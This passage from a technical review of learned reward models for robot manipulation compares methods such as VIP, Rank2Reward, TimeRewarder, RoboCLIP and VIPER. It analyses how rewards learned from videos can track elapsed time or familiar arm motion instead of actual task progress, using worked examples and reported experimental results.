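| Task | VIP, equal weights | VIP, weighted by reward | R3M, weighted by reward |
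|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

These gains are large even for such small samples. However, three of the four datasets contained only successes. On those three, the reward had to pick out the important steps of a successful attempt, such as grasping the edge of the towel, but did not have to detect failures.

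Ma and colleagues also compared VIP's rewards in the simulated kitchen with hand-written ones. For 8 of the 12 tasks, the two were highly correlated from at least one camera angle, with $R^2$ as high as 0.95. But the hand-written reward measured how closely both the robot's pose and the object's pose matched the goal, so a high correlation could come partly from the arm's pose.

### Goals in words

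*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends VIP to written goals by adding a second network that turns text into a vector in the same space. It keeps VIP's loss for images and adds the contrastive loss used to train CLIP, a widely used image-text model. This second loss brings a video's last frame close to the video's description and pushes the last frames of other videos away from it. The robot can then be rewarded according to its current image's distance from either a goal image or a written goal.

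If a video consists of one frame repeated, VIP's loss with a text goal reduces to CLIP's loss, up to constants. LIV measures closeness by the angle between two vectors, which limits its scores, so inflating the embedding cannot lower the loss indefinitely.

Ma and colleagues started from CLIP and trained LIV on about 90,000 clips of people working in their kitchens. They then had a planner choose actions using LIV's distance to a written goal. Without any training on the test environments, LIV succeeded in 1.3% of attempts in the simulated kitchen and 29.7% in a second set of simulated tasks. Fine-tuning on data from each environment raised these rates to 20.0% and 55.2%. LOREL, an earlier model that judges whether the change between two frames completes an instruction, reached 16.8% and 47.9% at best. Fine-tuned LIV's lead over LOREL in the kitchen is smaller than the reported spread between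 runs. The general notion of progress learned from human video was thus a useful starting point for language rewards, but it was nearly useless in the kitchen without data from that environment.

Training matches only the last frame of each video with the text. If the arm always ends in a similar place, the model learns to match the sentence "put the apple in the pot" with an image that includes that arm position.

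### Timing and direction

Closeness in time carries no information about direction. Reversing a video turns a frame 0.2 seconds before the anchor into one 0.2 seconds after it, which leaves the one-camera time-contrastive loss unchanged. Training on a video of a person setting a table would therefore produce the same embedding as training on the reversed video, in which the table empties. XIRL's matching procedure also gives the same result if every video is reversed. The reward gains a direction only when an engineer chooses the last frames as the goal.

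VIP's training uses the direction of time, since its loss counts the steps to a later frame. But the distance it learns from one image to another equals the distance back. A cup can fall from a shelf to the table in one step and take four steps to put back, and a symmetric distance cannot represent both numbers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry assumes a reversible environment and suggest asymmetric distances as a remedy, although they did not see the assumption affect performance in practice.

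VIP also depends on videos in which people are working toward a goal. It samples excerpts and treats the last frame of each as the goal, which makes little sense if the person was wandering. In *VLD*, Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) describe this problem in a related model for robot navigation, which predicts the number of steps to a goal image. When they trained it only on real-world video, its predictions were nearly the same for every image. They attribute this to internet walking videos in which people are often not heading for a goal. Adding simulated journeys along the shortest path to the training data solved the problem.

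The same researchers used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for a random order, to test how well VIP's distances followed the order of frames on the way to a goal. On routes through simulated homes, the released VIP model scored 0.29 over 20 steps and 0.17 over 100. Retraining it on navigation data raised these scores to 0.55 and 0.38, compared with 0.82 and 0.61 for their own model. VIP was designed for manipulation, so its low scores reflect how far it generalises and are weak evidence of its accuracy on manipulation tasks.

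### The arm and the cup

Distance to a goal image can reflect anything that changes on the way there. The task of putting a cup on a shelf shows why successful videos do not settle what it reflects. Let $a$ be how far the arm has travelled along its usual path and $c$ how far the cup has come, each from 0 to 1. Suppose the embedding encodes just these two quantities and gives the arm a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A score that equals 1 at the goal is

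$$s = 1 - \sqrt{w(1-a)^2 + (1-w)(1-c)^2}$$

In the successful run, $a$ and $c$ are equal in every frame, so the scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for every weight $w$. The distance between any two frames is also the same for every $w$, so a loss that depends only on these distances has the same value whether the embedding represents the cup or the arm.

The other runs give these scores:

| Run and weight on the arm | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ |
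|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped, $w=0$ (cup only) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped, $w=0.8$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Dropped, $w=1$ (arm only) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Stalled, any $w$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reversed, any $w$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The stalled and reversed runs show that the score does not track elapsed time, but they can't establish whether it responds to the cup, because the arm also stalls and retraces its path. In the dropped run with a weight of 0.8, losing the cup does not lower the reward, and the robot receives a little more for opening an empty gripper at the shelf.

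In such tests, the reversed run scores badly only if the goal image still shows the cup on the shelf. VIP's published distance curves use the last frame of each video as its goal, which is reasonable for a successful run. In a failed run, the distance to the last frame would necessarily reach zero at the end, even though the cup is still on the table.

Real embeddings have no single weight $w$, and the evidence on what they capture is mixed. The pouring embedding was better at detecting the hand than the liquid. But Ma and colleagues found that planning with VIP reduced the error in the object's position as well as the arm's across a range of tasks and camera angles.

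### Failed attempts

Zakka and colleagues give an early example from a drawer-opening task. When the arm collided with the drawer instead of opening it, XIRL still gave a partial reward for moving towards it, while the true reward stayed at zero. They present this as an advantage, which it is for a robot that has not yet learned to reach the drawer, but the same reward would be a misleading measure of how far the drawer had opened.

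Liu and colleagues later looked at VIP's scores on failed attempts. In one, the robot moved as if opening a window without touching the handle, and VIP's score rose because the images resembled a success. In another, the robot grasped a basketball but never lifted it, and VIP did not reward the grasp. When the researchers plotted the embeddings for the window task, successful and failed attempts did not separate clearly. They attribute this partly to the goal image, because the embedding becomes less informative when the robot is far from the goal.

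The curves come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and they compare one successful and one failed attempt per task. The researchers retrained VIP on 100 demonstrations of each task, starting from a pretrained vision network, whereas the released model learned from tens of thousands of varied clips. Ma and colleagues had already found that VIP trained from scratch on a single task's small dataset failed on all four real-robot tasks, probably because of overfitting. The curves are therefore better evidence about training with VIP's loss on a small set of successful demonstrations than about the released model.

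### Necessary detours

A correct movement can also take the robot further from the goal image. Ma and colleagues used LIV to score a video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, and the distance to the goal rose in the middle of the video. The robot was lifting the hat higher than necessary at that point, so they interpret the rise as a sign of a suboptimal action. But if a tall vase had been in the way, the robot would have needed to lift the hat that high, and a distance measure that responds mainly to the hat's height would still have risen.

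Suppose the task is to put a cup in a closed cupboard and shut the door again. The door is closed in both the first image and the goal image, so opening it makes the scene look less like the goal. An embedding that had learned the number of steps remaining would place the open door closer to the goal than the first image, because the robot has to open the door to complete the task, while one that relies on general visual resemblance would place it further away.

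Such reversals are common even in recordings of robots doing a task. In Ma and colleagues' robot data, VIP's distance to the last frame increased at 24% of steps, compared with 32% for R3M. They treat these increases as defects in the reward, although the robot could actually have been taking a detour in some cases.

With a difference reward, a detour does not change the total reward, but it can still prevent the robot from finding the solution. The planner in the VIP experiments looked 12 actions ahead. If the distance took more than 12 actions to return to its starting value, staying still would score higher than beginning the detour. A robot learning by trial and error would have to complete the whole detour by chance before it got any benefit.

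Ma and colleagues note that a static image cannot fully specify a task that requires particular intermediate steps. For example, if a robot has to stir a pot three times and put the spoon back, the goal image may look the same as the first frame. The robot would then get its highest score before it moves.

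## Rewards trained on the position and order of frames

Time labels still work when a task includes a detour, such as opening a closed cupboard to put a cup inside. Every demonstration starts with the door closed and shows it open later, so the open door gets a higher score. But Liang and colleagues note in their survey of reward models that a score learned from demonstration time can rise when the arm pulls back, whether or not that helps the task.

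Time labels take several forms, and a demonstration's pace affects them differently. The table shows the labels for two frames of the cup task in two demonstrations. One is the steady five-frame run, and in the other the operator waits four extra steps before grasping the cup.

| Label | Steady run, first frame | Steady run, cup grasped | Delayed run, first frame | Delayed run, cup grasped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
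| Fraction of recording elapsed | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Steps remaining | 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.95 to the power of steps remaining | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Order | lower | higher | lower | higher |

### Goal proximity

In *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021) trained a network $f$ to predict the label in the third row, $\delta^{T-t}$ with $\delta = 0.95$. The last frame of a demonstration gets the label 1, and a frame 50 steps earlier gets 0.08.

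A network that has seen only demonstrations may give high scores to unfamiliar states, and a policy can learn to seek those states out. The researchers therefore kept training the network on the robot's own attempts, with a label of 0 for every state in them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[(f(s_t) - \delta^{T-t})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[f(s_t)^2\big]$$

The reward is the increase in proximity, minus a penalty for uncertainty:

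$$r_t = f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t) - \lambda\, U(s_{t+1})$$

Here $f$ is the average output of five networks, $U$ is the standard deviation of their outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The zeros supply examples from outside the demonstrations, but they record who visited a state, not how much of the task was done there. If $p_E(s)$ and $p_\pi(s)$ are the frequencies of a state in the demonstrations and in the robot's attempts, the output with the lowest loss is

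$$f^*(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_\pi(s)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^{T-t}\mid s\big]$$

When a state is equally frequent in the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, its score is half the demonstration label. When it is nine times as frequent in the attempts, its score is a tenth of the label, so a grasp worth 0.86 falls to about 0.09. States from successful attempts get zeros too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the network's training early or lowering its learning rate. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) argues that the zeros also discourage exploration, because they lower the score of undemonstrated states that might offer a shorter route to the goal.

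But removing the zeros was worse. In a simulated task where an arm had to pick up a block, the policy failed when the network learned only from demonstrations. With the full method, it succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for a policy that copied the demonstrator's actions. The starting and target positions varied more in this test than in the demonstrations, so the score had generalised to new positions. However, the network received exact positions from the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network that sees only images would follow the block or the arm.

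### Frame ranking

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, discard the numbers and keep only the order. Their network gives each image $s$ a score $u(s)$, and training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. For two frames of one demonstration, the model's probability that frame $i$ outranks frame $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)} + e^{u(s_j)}}$$

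The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability when $i$ is the later frame. The recording gives the order of the frames, so nobody has to compare them by hand.

Training on the order of frames removes the assumption of an even pace. In the delayed run, the grasp has to score higher than the frames before it, however long the wait. But the spacing of the scores means little. Once a network puts every pair in the right order, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further, so the data do not determine how large a gap should be, and a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 does not mean that the robot has done another fifth of the task.

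Frame ranking still treats later frames as better. If an operator lifts the cup, drops it and then recovers, the loss falls when the model scores the frame with the dropped cup above the earlier frame with the lifted cup. Other demonstrations without a drop may outweigh this one, but nothing in the method marks the drop as a setback. In a clean demonstration, sorting the frames by the arm's progress or by the cup's gives the same order, so the ranking cannot show which of them matters.

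Yang and colleagues justify the order by assuming that the true reward is positive in every state, so that value rises along an optimal demonstration. But a positive reward doesn't guarantee that value rises. Without discounting, value falls, because each reward collected leaves less to collect. Value does rise if every step before the goal carries a penalty, as in the argument for time labels.

To turn the ranking into a reward, they first convert each score into a number between 0 and 1, $p(s) = 1/(1+e^{-u(s)})$. They then add a classifier, $D(s)$, which estimates the probability that an image came from a demonstration and not from the robot's own attempts. The complete reward is

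$$r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha\,\big[\log D(s) - \log(1-D(s))\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the classifier. If an image could equally well have come from either source, $D$ is 0.5 and the second part is zero. If $D$ is 0.1, the second part is about $-2.2\alpha$. This keeps the policy near the demonstrated states, where the ranking has some basis.

A small maze shows why the ranking needed a classifier. A ranking trained on 20 demonstrations of a point moving past two walls to a goal gave high scores to areas that no demonstration had entered, and moving greedily towards higher scores did not necessarily lead to the goal. As the policy practised, the classifier learned to lower the reward in those areas.

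On a real robot arm, the combined reward produced successful policies for six tasks, each in under two hours of practice. With a reward based on a similar classifier alone, the arm learned only to reach and push. In the sweeping task, it left 60% of the objects on the table with that reward and none with the combined reward. Ranking therefore gave useful guidance when a classifier limited it. However, the classifier responds to changes in the background, and the method needs a separate model for every task.

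### A frame's place between start and goal

One model can serve many tasks if it also receives images of the start and the goal. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, draw three frames $i$, $j$ and $g$ in order from a video and train a network to predict where the middle one lies:

$$\text{target} = \frac{j-i}{g-i}$$

This again assumes an even pace between the two outer frames. To allow for ambiguous images, the network outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The training target is a narrow normal distribution around the value above, and the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The reward is $\mu - 0.4H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted distribution. Entropy grows with $\sigma$, so the reward is lower for images whose position the network predicts with more uncertainty.

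During reinforcement learning, Ayalew and colleagues refine the network with a procedure they call push-back. They train it to output 0.9 times its current estimate for images from the robot's own attempts, while continuing to train it on demonstrations. Push-back lowers scores more gradually than a label of 0 would, but the reductions can compound. Ten reductions of 10% would turn a score of 1 into about 0.35 if nothing counteracted them.

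They tested the reward on six simulated tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. Each task had 100 demonstrations, and the robot practised for 1.5 million steps with no other reward. The method beat the alternatives on most tasks, and push-back helped particularly with opening a door and hammering. In the simplest task, reaching a point, performance peaked early and then declined, and the decline was greater with push-back. The researchers suspect that push-back kept penalising the robot after its behaviour already resembled the expert's.

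In a second experiment, they trained the network on about 1.3 million frames of people working in kitchens, then used it on a real robot without further training. For each of four tasks, they collected 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations and trained a policy to imitate them, giving more weight to steps with higher rewards. Their reward led to a higher average success rate than VIP or R3M, even though they had retrained both on the same kitchen videos. This is good evidence that a time-trained reward can help a policy learn from a mix of successes and failures, but weaker evidence that the reward tracks the object. In the failed demonstrations of one task, for example, the robot pushed a block halfway and stopped, so the arm's position alone could have shown that the push was incomplete.

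### Steps remaining

The step counts of Ghasemipour and colleagues are closer to value in the usual sense. Given a frame $o_t$ and a goal $g$ that the demonstration reaches at step $t'$, their model outputs a probability for every possible number of steps remaining. The loss is $-\log p(t'-t \mid o_t, g)$. The average of the predicted distribution, $d(o,g)$, gives the reward:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

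Writing $V = -d$ for the demonstrator's value and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, they split this reward into two parts:

$$r_t = (1-\gamma)\,V(o_{t+1}) + \big[\gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)\big]$$

The bracketed part is a potential-based term, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved does not change which policies are optimal. The remaining part rewards the robot for being in states from which the demonstrator usually finished soon. An error in the learned step count therefore stays in the objective, even though the robot is rewarded only for differences in that count.

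The same prediction also determines when an attempt ends. If the model estimates that only a few steps remain, the system records a success and stops the attempt. The researchers found this more reliable than training the model to classify success directly. However, an image that wrongly looks finished both gives the robot a large reward and ends the attempt before anything can correct the mistake.

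On a tabletop benchmark in which a robot follows written instructions, practice with this method added 10% to the robot time and raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. The estimate of remaining steps can also capture more than visible progress. In one peg-insertion attempt, the robot picked up a dropped peg at an angle that made insertion impossible, and the estimate stayed high. It fell when the robot dropped the peg again, because a better grasp was now possible.

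### Frames shown in order

Unlike a model that scores single images, a model that receives a whole video can use each frame's position in the input to determine how late the frame occurs.

In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked a general vision-language model to estimate the percentage of a task completed in each frame of a video. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages whatever the video's quality, and often whatever the task description. One of their hypotheses is that these models learned from videos in chronological order, so the order became a cue.

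Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames. The model receives the task description, the true first frame, and 30 frames of the video in random order, then estimates how much of the task is complete in each, as a percentage. The first frame stays in place because many robot videos look equally plausible backwards. The model has access to all the frames and its earlier estimates, which keeps the percentages consistent. When the researchers gave it one frame at a time on a large robot dataset, the correlation between the percentages and the frame order (VOC) fell from 0.74 to −0.08.

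The method needs no robot training, though examples can improve it. Each example is another shuffled video with the correct percentages attached, which are again the fraction of the video elapsed. Even a video of a person doing the task helps.

After shuffling, a frame's position in the input no longer shows when it was recorded, so the model can't produce a rising curve by counting. Shuffling leaves every visual sign that a frame comes late in the run, such as an arm near the shelf or an open gripper. The model can also compare frames, follow the arm's movement from the first frame, and reconstruct most of the sequence. It can still order the frames in the dropped run, where the arm travels to the shelf without the cup. In the stalled run, the last four frames are identical, so the model has no way to order them.

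Ma and colleagues used this difficulty to detect failures. They counted an attempt as successful if the correlation with frame order reached 0.5. On simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, where roughly half the attempts succeeded, this classified 71% of them correctly, or 75% with one example. Asking the model directly whether the attempt had succeeded was correct 62% of the time. Without shuffling, successes and failures had similar distributions of correlations, so shuffling clearly recovered some information about quality. But failed attempts often contain repeated or irregular movement, which is hard to order, and a smooth attempt that misses its object could still count as a success.

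The team also used GVL's scores to weight the steps of human-operated demonstrations for seven real two-armed tasks, with ten test attempts per task. The weighting improved the policy on four tasks, made no difference on one and made it worse on two, where the overhead camera did not show the robot's progress clearly.

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same shortcut during training. Its model uses eight frames to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete. The labels come directly from timestamps, so the training data can combine over 7,000 hours of human, robot and simulated video, divided into about three million segments with instructions. Because recordings often continue after the task is done, the researchers trim some segments to approximate the moment of completion. Every frame from then on gets a label of 0.

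The labels run up to 636 seconds, and most are close to zero. The model divides this range into 256 values, spaced more closely where labels are common, and outputs a probability for each one. Training splits each label between the two nearest values and uses a cross-entropy loss, so a large error in seconds doesn't produce an equally large correction. The predicted time is the mean of this distribution. A second output estimates the time between neighbouring frames in the input, which is negative when the second frame is the earlier one. In reinforcement learning, the predicted time is used as a potential, so the robot receives reward as the estimate falls.

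Three measures make it harder for the model to rely on elapsed time. The eight frames come from irregular moments, training sometimes changes their order, and the network estimates the time for each frame without access to its estimates for the others. The third measure stops the model from simply continuing a trend. GVL does the opposite, using earlier estimates to help keep later ones consistent. ReWiND guards against reliance on elapsed time in another way, by marking the position of only the first frame.

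Huang and colleagues report that their model, trained without comparison labels, reached a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.704 on a test of ranking executions from unfamiliar settings. The best model trained on comparisons between executions reached 0.655, and a model trained only on normalised progress reached 0.292. Using seconds instead of percentages may not explain the whole difference, because the model was also trained to describe the video, check the instruction and judge success. When it provided the reward for practice on real robots, the success rate was 72.5%, compared with 52.5% for the strongest alternative.

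### TimeRewarder and the best case for time labels

Liu and colleagues train TimeRewarder on pairs of frames. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames, the target is the signed distance

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

which lies between −1 and 1. Swapping the frames changes only the sign, a property called antisymmetry. Every demonstration thus also supplies examples of going backwards, without anyone recording a failure. The model needs no goal image.

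The reward for a step is the predicted distance between the robot's previous image and its current one. In a video of 101 frames that distance is only 0.01, so the model has to be accurate over very short gaps. Training therefore selects a gap of $\Delta$ frames with probability proportional to $1/\Delta$, so a gap of one frame is ten times as likely as a gap of ten. The model predicts a probability for each of 20 bins covering the range from −1 to 1. If two neighbouring bins stand for −0.05 and 0.05, a target of 0.01 puts 40% of the probability on the lower bin and 60% on the upper one. The loss is the cross-entropy between these targets and the model's output.

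Antisymmetry also implies that a stalled robot should get no reward, because two identical images should score 0, the only number equal to its own negative. However, the network only learns antisymmetry from examples, and its architecture does not guarantee it. Training on reversed pairs also does not separate the arm's motion from the cup's, since both return to the start.

TimeRewarder's results are the best available evidence for learning rewards from time. It reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten Meta-World tasks, with 200,000 interactions per task and eight random seeds. It also beat the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on nine of the ten. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written reward providing limited guidance before the arm touches the object.

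Two conditions matter for interpreting this result. First, each task had 100 expert videos made by scripted controllers, which don't hesitate or wander as people do, so the videos nearly meet the assumptions under which elapsed time equals progress. Second, the simulator gave the robot a binary success bonus, which the researchers set to ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 attempts. A policy that collected time-based reward without finishing the task would miss this bonus.

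Without the success signal, the robot trained with TimeRewarder never completed a task within 200,000 frames, although it had begun to complete parts of some. PROGRESSOR learned without a success signal, but over 1.5 million steps, so TimeRewarder might also have succeeded with more practice. Still, the experiment shows that the fast learning depended on both rewards together.

The researchers ran ablations, removing one component of the training method at a time. Without reversed pairs, the model treated failed grasps as partial success, and performance dropped sharply on two tasks with many such grasps, pushing an object with a stick and putting a basketball in a basket. Choosing all gaps with equal probability hurt performance on tasks that depend on small, precise movements. Predicting the distance as a single number instead of using bins caused large drops on the basketball task and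 on removing a nut from a peg, where a long preparation leads to a brief decisive action.

Liu and colleagues also tried simpler targets. The model did worse when it estimated elapsed time from one image, always measured from the first frame, or was trained to restore the order of shuffled frames. Adding backward examples to PROGRESSOR improved it on two tasks, but it remained well behind on the stick and basketball tasks.

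Human videos helped most when robot demonstrations were scarce. In three tasks, neither 20 human videos nor a single robot demonstration was enough on its own for a high success rate, but combining them worked much better. With 100 robot demonstrations, adding the human videos made learning only slightly faster.

The researchers also compared the rewards on the two failed attempts that had exposed VIP's weaknesses. When the robot grasped the basketball without lifting it, TimeRewarder rewarded the grasp and then distinguished this attempt from a successful one, as Rank2Reward did, while PROGRESSOR's score levelled off after the grasp. When the arm missed the window handle, Rank2Reward's score rose, as VIP's had, and PROGRESSOR's spiked early. TimeRewarder's score rose only when the robot touched the window. These two selected failures don't show how often TimeRewarder would reward an arm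 for making the right movements without doing the task.

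## Rewards that score familiar motion

Some reward models that use no time labels can still give a high score to a familiar movement that doesn't complete the task, because they measure how closely a robot's behaviour resembles the videos they learned from. The main examples date from 2021 to 2023. Liang and colleagues describe more recent models that learn from many robot tasks and from both failed and successful attempts.

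### Familiar motion and elapsed time

Two more runs of the cup task, each five frames long, show how this error differs from tracking elapsed time. In the empty-hand run, the gripper closes beside the cup, then the arm follows its usual path to the shelf and the gripper opens. In the unusual-route run, the robot grips the cup by the rim, swings it around the side of the shelf and sets it down in the right place. The table shows what three idealised scores would be at the end of each run.

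| Score | Empty-hand run | Unusual-route run |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 1 |
| Resemblance to demonstrated motion | high | low |
| Task progress | 0 | 1 |

The empty-hand run alone doesn't show which of the two errors a reward is making, because a reward that tracks elapsed time and one that scores familiar motion both rate it highly. The unusual route does, because it lowers only the motion-based score. A model trained on time labels can make either error. Rank2Reward's score rose for the arm that missed the window handle. Liang and colleagues' benchmark includes similar cases from real robots, such as wiping with an empty gripper.

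### Deciding whether two videos show the same task

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a classifier called DVD on pairs of videos. Its output $R$ is the estimated probability that both videos show the same task, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(d_i, d_i') + \log(1 - R(d_i, d_j))\big]$$

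Here $d_i$ and $d_i'$ show the same task and $d_j$ shows a different one. The training data combined robot demonstrations with short clips of people, sorted into categories such as "closing something". Someone sets the robot a task by supplying a video of a person doing it. A second network predicts the video that each of 100 candidate action sequences would produce, and the robot carries out one of the five sequences whose predicted videos best match the person's video.

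DVD therefore measures whether two videos belong to the same category. The negative examples come from other categories, so no training pair contrasts a closed drawer with a failed attempt to close it. As a result, the path of the hand may be enough to tell closing from pushing. Training also uses random excerpts of 20 to 40 frames, and an excerpt that ends before a drawer shuts still counts as closing. A few categories do depend on the effect of the motion, including one in which people poke an object too lightly to move it.

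Human videos did help the classifier generalise. On three simulated tasks that were absent from training, the average success rate was 32.7% with robot videos alone and 55.1% with nine categories of human video added. Random actions succeeded 20.4% of the time. In a new setting, a real robot using a version with six categories of human video closed a toy kitchen door in 13 of 20 attempts and pushed a tissue box to the left in 14 of 20. With robot videos alone, the best results were 5 for the door and 8 for the box.

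The version trained without human videos closed the drawer in 67% of attempts in simulation but turned the tap in only 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the robot was moving to the same area whatever the task. Accuracy at comparing videos did not reveal this problem. A classifier trained only on robot videos reached 99% on held-out videos, compared with 89% for one that also used 12 categories of human video, but adding the human videos led to better control.

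The researchers tested only coarse tasks, in which the correct arm movement usually produces the right effect. Success in these tasks is weak evidence that the classifier detects the effect rather than the movement.

### Similarity in a video embedding

RoboCLIP replaces the trained classifier with an existing network. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, used S3D, which had learned from short clips of people doing everyday activities and the accompanying descriptions. S3D turns either a video or a sentence into an embedding. The robot receives nothing until the end of its attempt, when the reward is

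$$r_T = z^d \cdot z^v$$

where $z^v$ is the embedding of 32 frames spread over the attempt, and $z^d$ is the embedding of one demonstration or a written description. The dot product is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions, and it also depends on their lengths.

This measures how similar two summaries are, so the cup's final position affects the reward only if S3D's summary reflects it. Suppose the demonstration's dot product with itself is 1, of which 0.9 comes from the arm's motion and 0.1 from the cup's. An attempt that reproduces only the arm's motion, like the empty-hand run, would score 0.9, while one that reproduces only the cup's motion, like the unusual route, would score 0.1.

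RoboCLIP's policies learned to move a kettle and open two kinds of cabinet in a simulated kitchen, with one video demonstration as their only source of reward. Across the experiments, they performed two to three times as well as two older imitation methods before any further training, although those methods had access to exact positions.

The policies also copied mannerisms. In one demonstration, the arm twirled its wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The trained policy made the same twirl but missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. Sontakke and colleagues think that S3D still encodes motion in scenes so unlike its training videos, though it may not capture their meaning. In another experiment, they used CLIP to compare only the last image of each attempt with the written task. This image shows the outcome, but the reward provided no useful training signal, which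 they attribute to the missing information about motion.

In harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup, the robot sometimes approached the object but did not finish the task. Further training on one demonstration with recorded actions improved performance by about 200%. The researchers used the true task reward to choose the best policy from each training run, which would not be possible on a real robot without someone monitoring success.

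Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found weaknesses in this kind of similarity in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They scored agents' behaviour in video games against written instructions, using the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. When they reversed recordings, swapped the order of two subtasks or cut off the second one, the scores stayed high even though the recordings no longer fulfilled the instructions. Agents trained with these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. Rewarding wrong behaviour also did more damage than failing to reward correct behaviour. These experiments used other networks and no robots, so they show a risk of the method but do not measure RoboCLIP's error rate.

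*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that RoboCLIP judged simulated robot tasks less well than the paper's own model, which predicts progress. However, the paper's model was trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 related tasks in the same simulator, while RoboCLIP had no such training.

### Likelihood under a video model

Another approach rewards behaviour that a video model expects. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the next frame of expert videos. Their method, VIPER, uses the reward

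$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

The first term is the log-probability of the robot's next image given the earlier ones. In practice, the model uses a limited number of earlier frames. The second term rewards exploration, with weight $\beta$.

Exploration is needed because the most probable sequence may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical one has about 400 tails. Escontrela and colleagues therefore aim to match the whole distribution of expert videos, $p$, with the distribution of the robot's videos, $q$. The divergence to minimise is

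$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x_{1:T})] - H(q)$$

Reducing it requires videos that are likely under the expert model but also varied, as measured by the entropy $H(q)$. Without an exploration reward, the policy's behaviour collapsed.

VIPER's reward measures how predictable each image is. In the robot manipulation experiments, the model represents an image as 256 codes, and the reward is the sum of their log-probabilities. Suppose the gripper misses the cup and the probability of four of the codes falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The reward for that image falls by $4\ln 90$, or about 18. The model's training videos include no such failures, but once the recent frames show the cup still on the table, the model may predict that the cup will stay there. The penalty would then disappear even though the robot hasn't completed the task.

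VIPER performed well without any task reward. Escontrela and colleagues tested it on 28 tasks: 15 simulated control tasks, seven Atari games and six robot manipulation tasks. It came close to expert performance on the control tasks, though in some of these, such as balancing a pole, the task is largely the motion itself. The manipulation tasks are a more informative test, and on them VIPER did better than an agent trained on the true reward, which came only after a long sequence of correct actions.

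The researchers also report several misplaced rewards:

- In the manipulation tasks, the model initially assigned a high likelihood to a motionless arm, and the policies rarely moved. Neighbouring frames in the demonstrations were almost identical, so the researchers kept only every fourth frame.
- In the game Pong, the opponent never scored in the expert videos. Once the opponent scored a point during training, the agent became erratic. Hiding the scoreboard from the video model made its behaviour more stable.
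- When the image codes were too small, the model could miss important objects, such as the ball in Breakout.

Liang and colleagues exclude a video generator from their definition of a robotic reward model unless it has a separate component that evaluates the task. They argue that a generator's predictions describe what is probable or feasible, not whether the task is fulfilled.

### Uncertainty about the next frame

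*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) identified the opposite error in VIPER. VIPER's scores dropped sharply on expert videos that differed from its training videos, even though the behaviour in them was also optimal. This resembles the unusual-route test, because the behaviour was correct but unfamiliar.

Their alternative uses a diffusion model, which generates possible next frames by gradually removing noise. The model's predictions vary less after expert behaviour than after random behaviour, so the reward is the negative entropy of those predictions:

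$$r_t^{\text{ent}} = -H\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)\big)$$

This reward measures how certain the model is about what follows the last two frames, and its formula does not use the frame that actually follows. If the model is confident about what comes next when an empty gripper nears the shelf, the robot can get a high reward without the cup.

The complete reward adds a bonus for novelty and a reward for success:

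$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,\bar r_t^{\text{ent}} + \alpha\, r_t^{\text{novel}} + r_t^{\text{success}}$$

The bar means the entropy reward is rescaled using its mean and standard deviation on expert videos. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.95 for nearly every task and describe the success reward as crucial for complex tasks.

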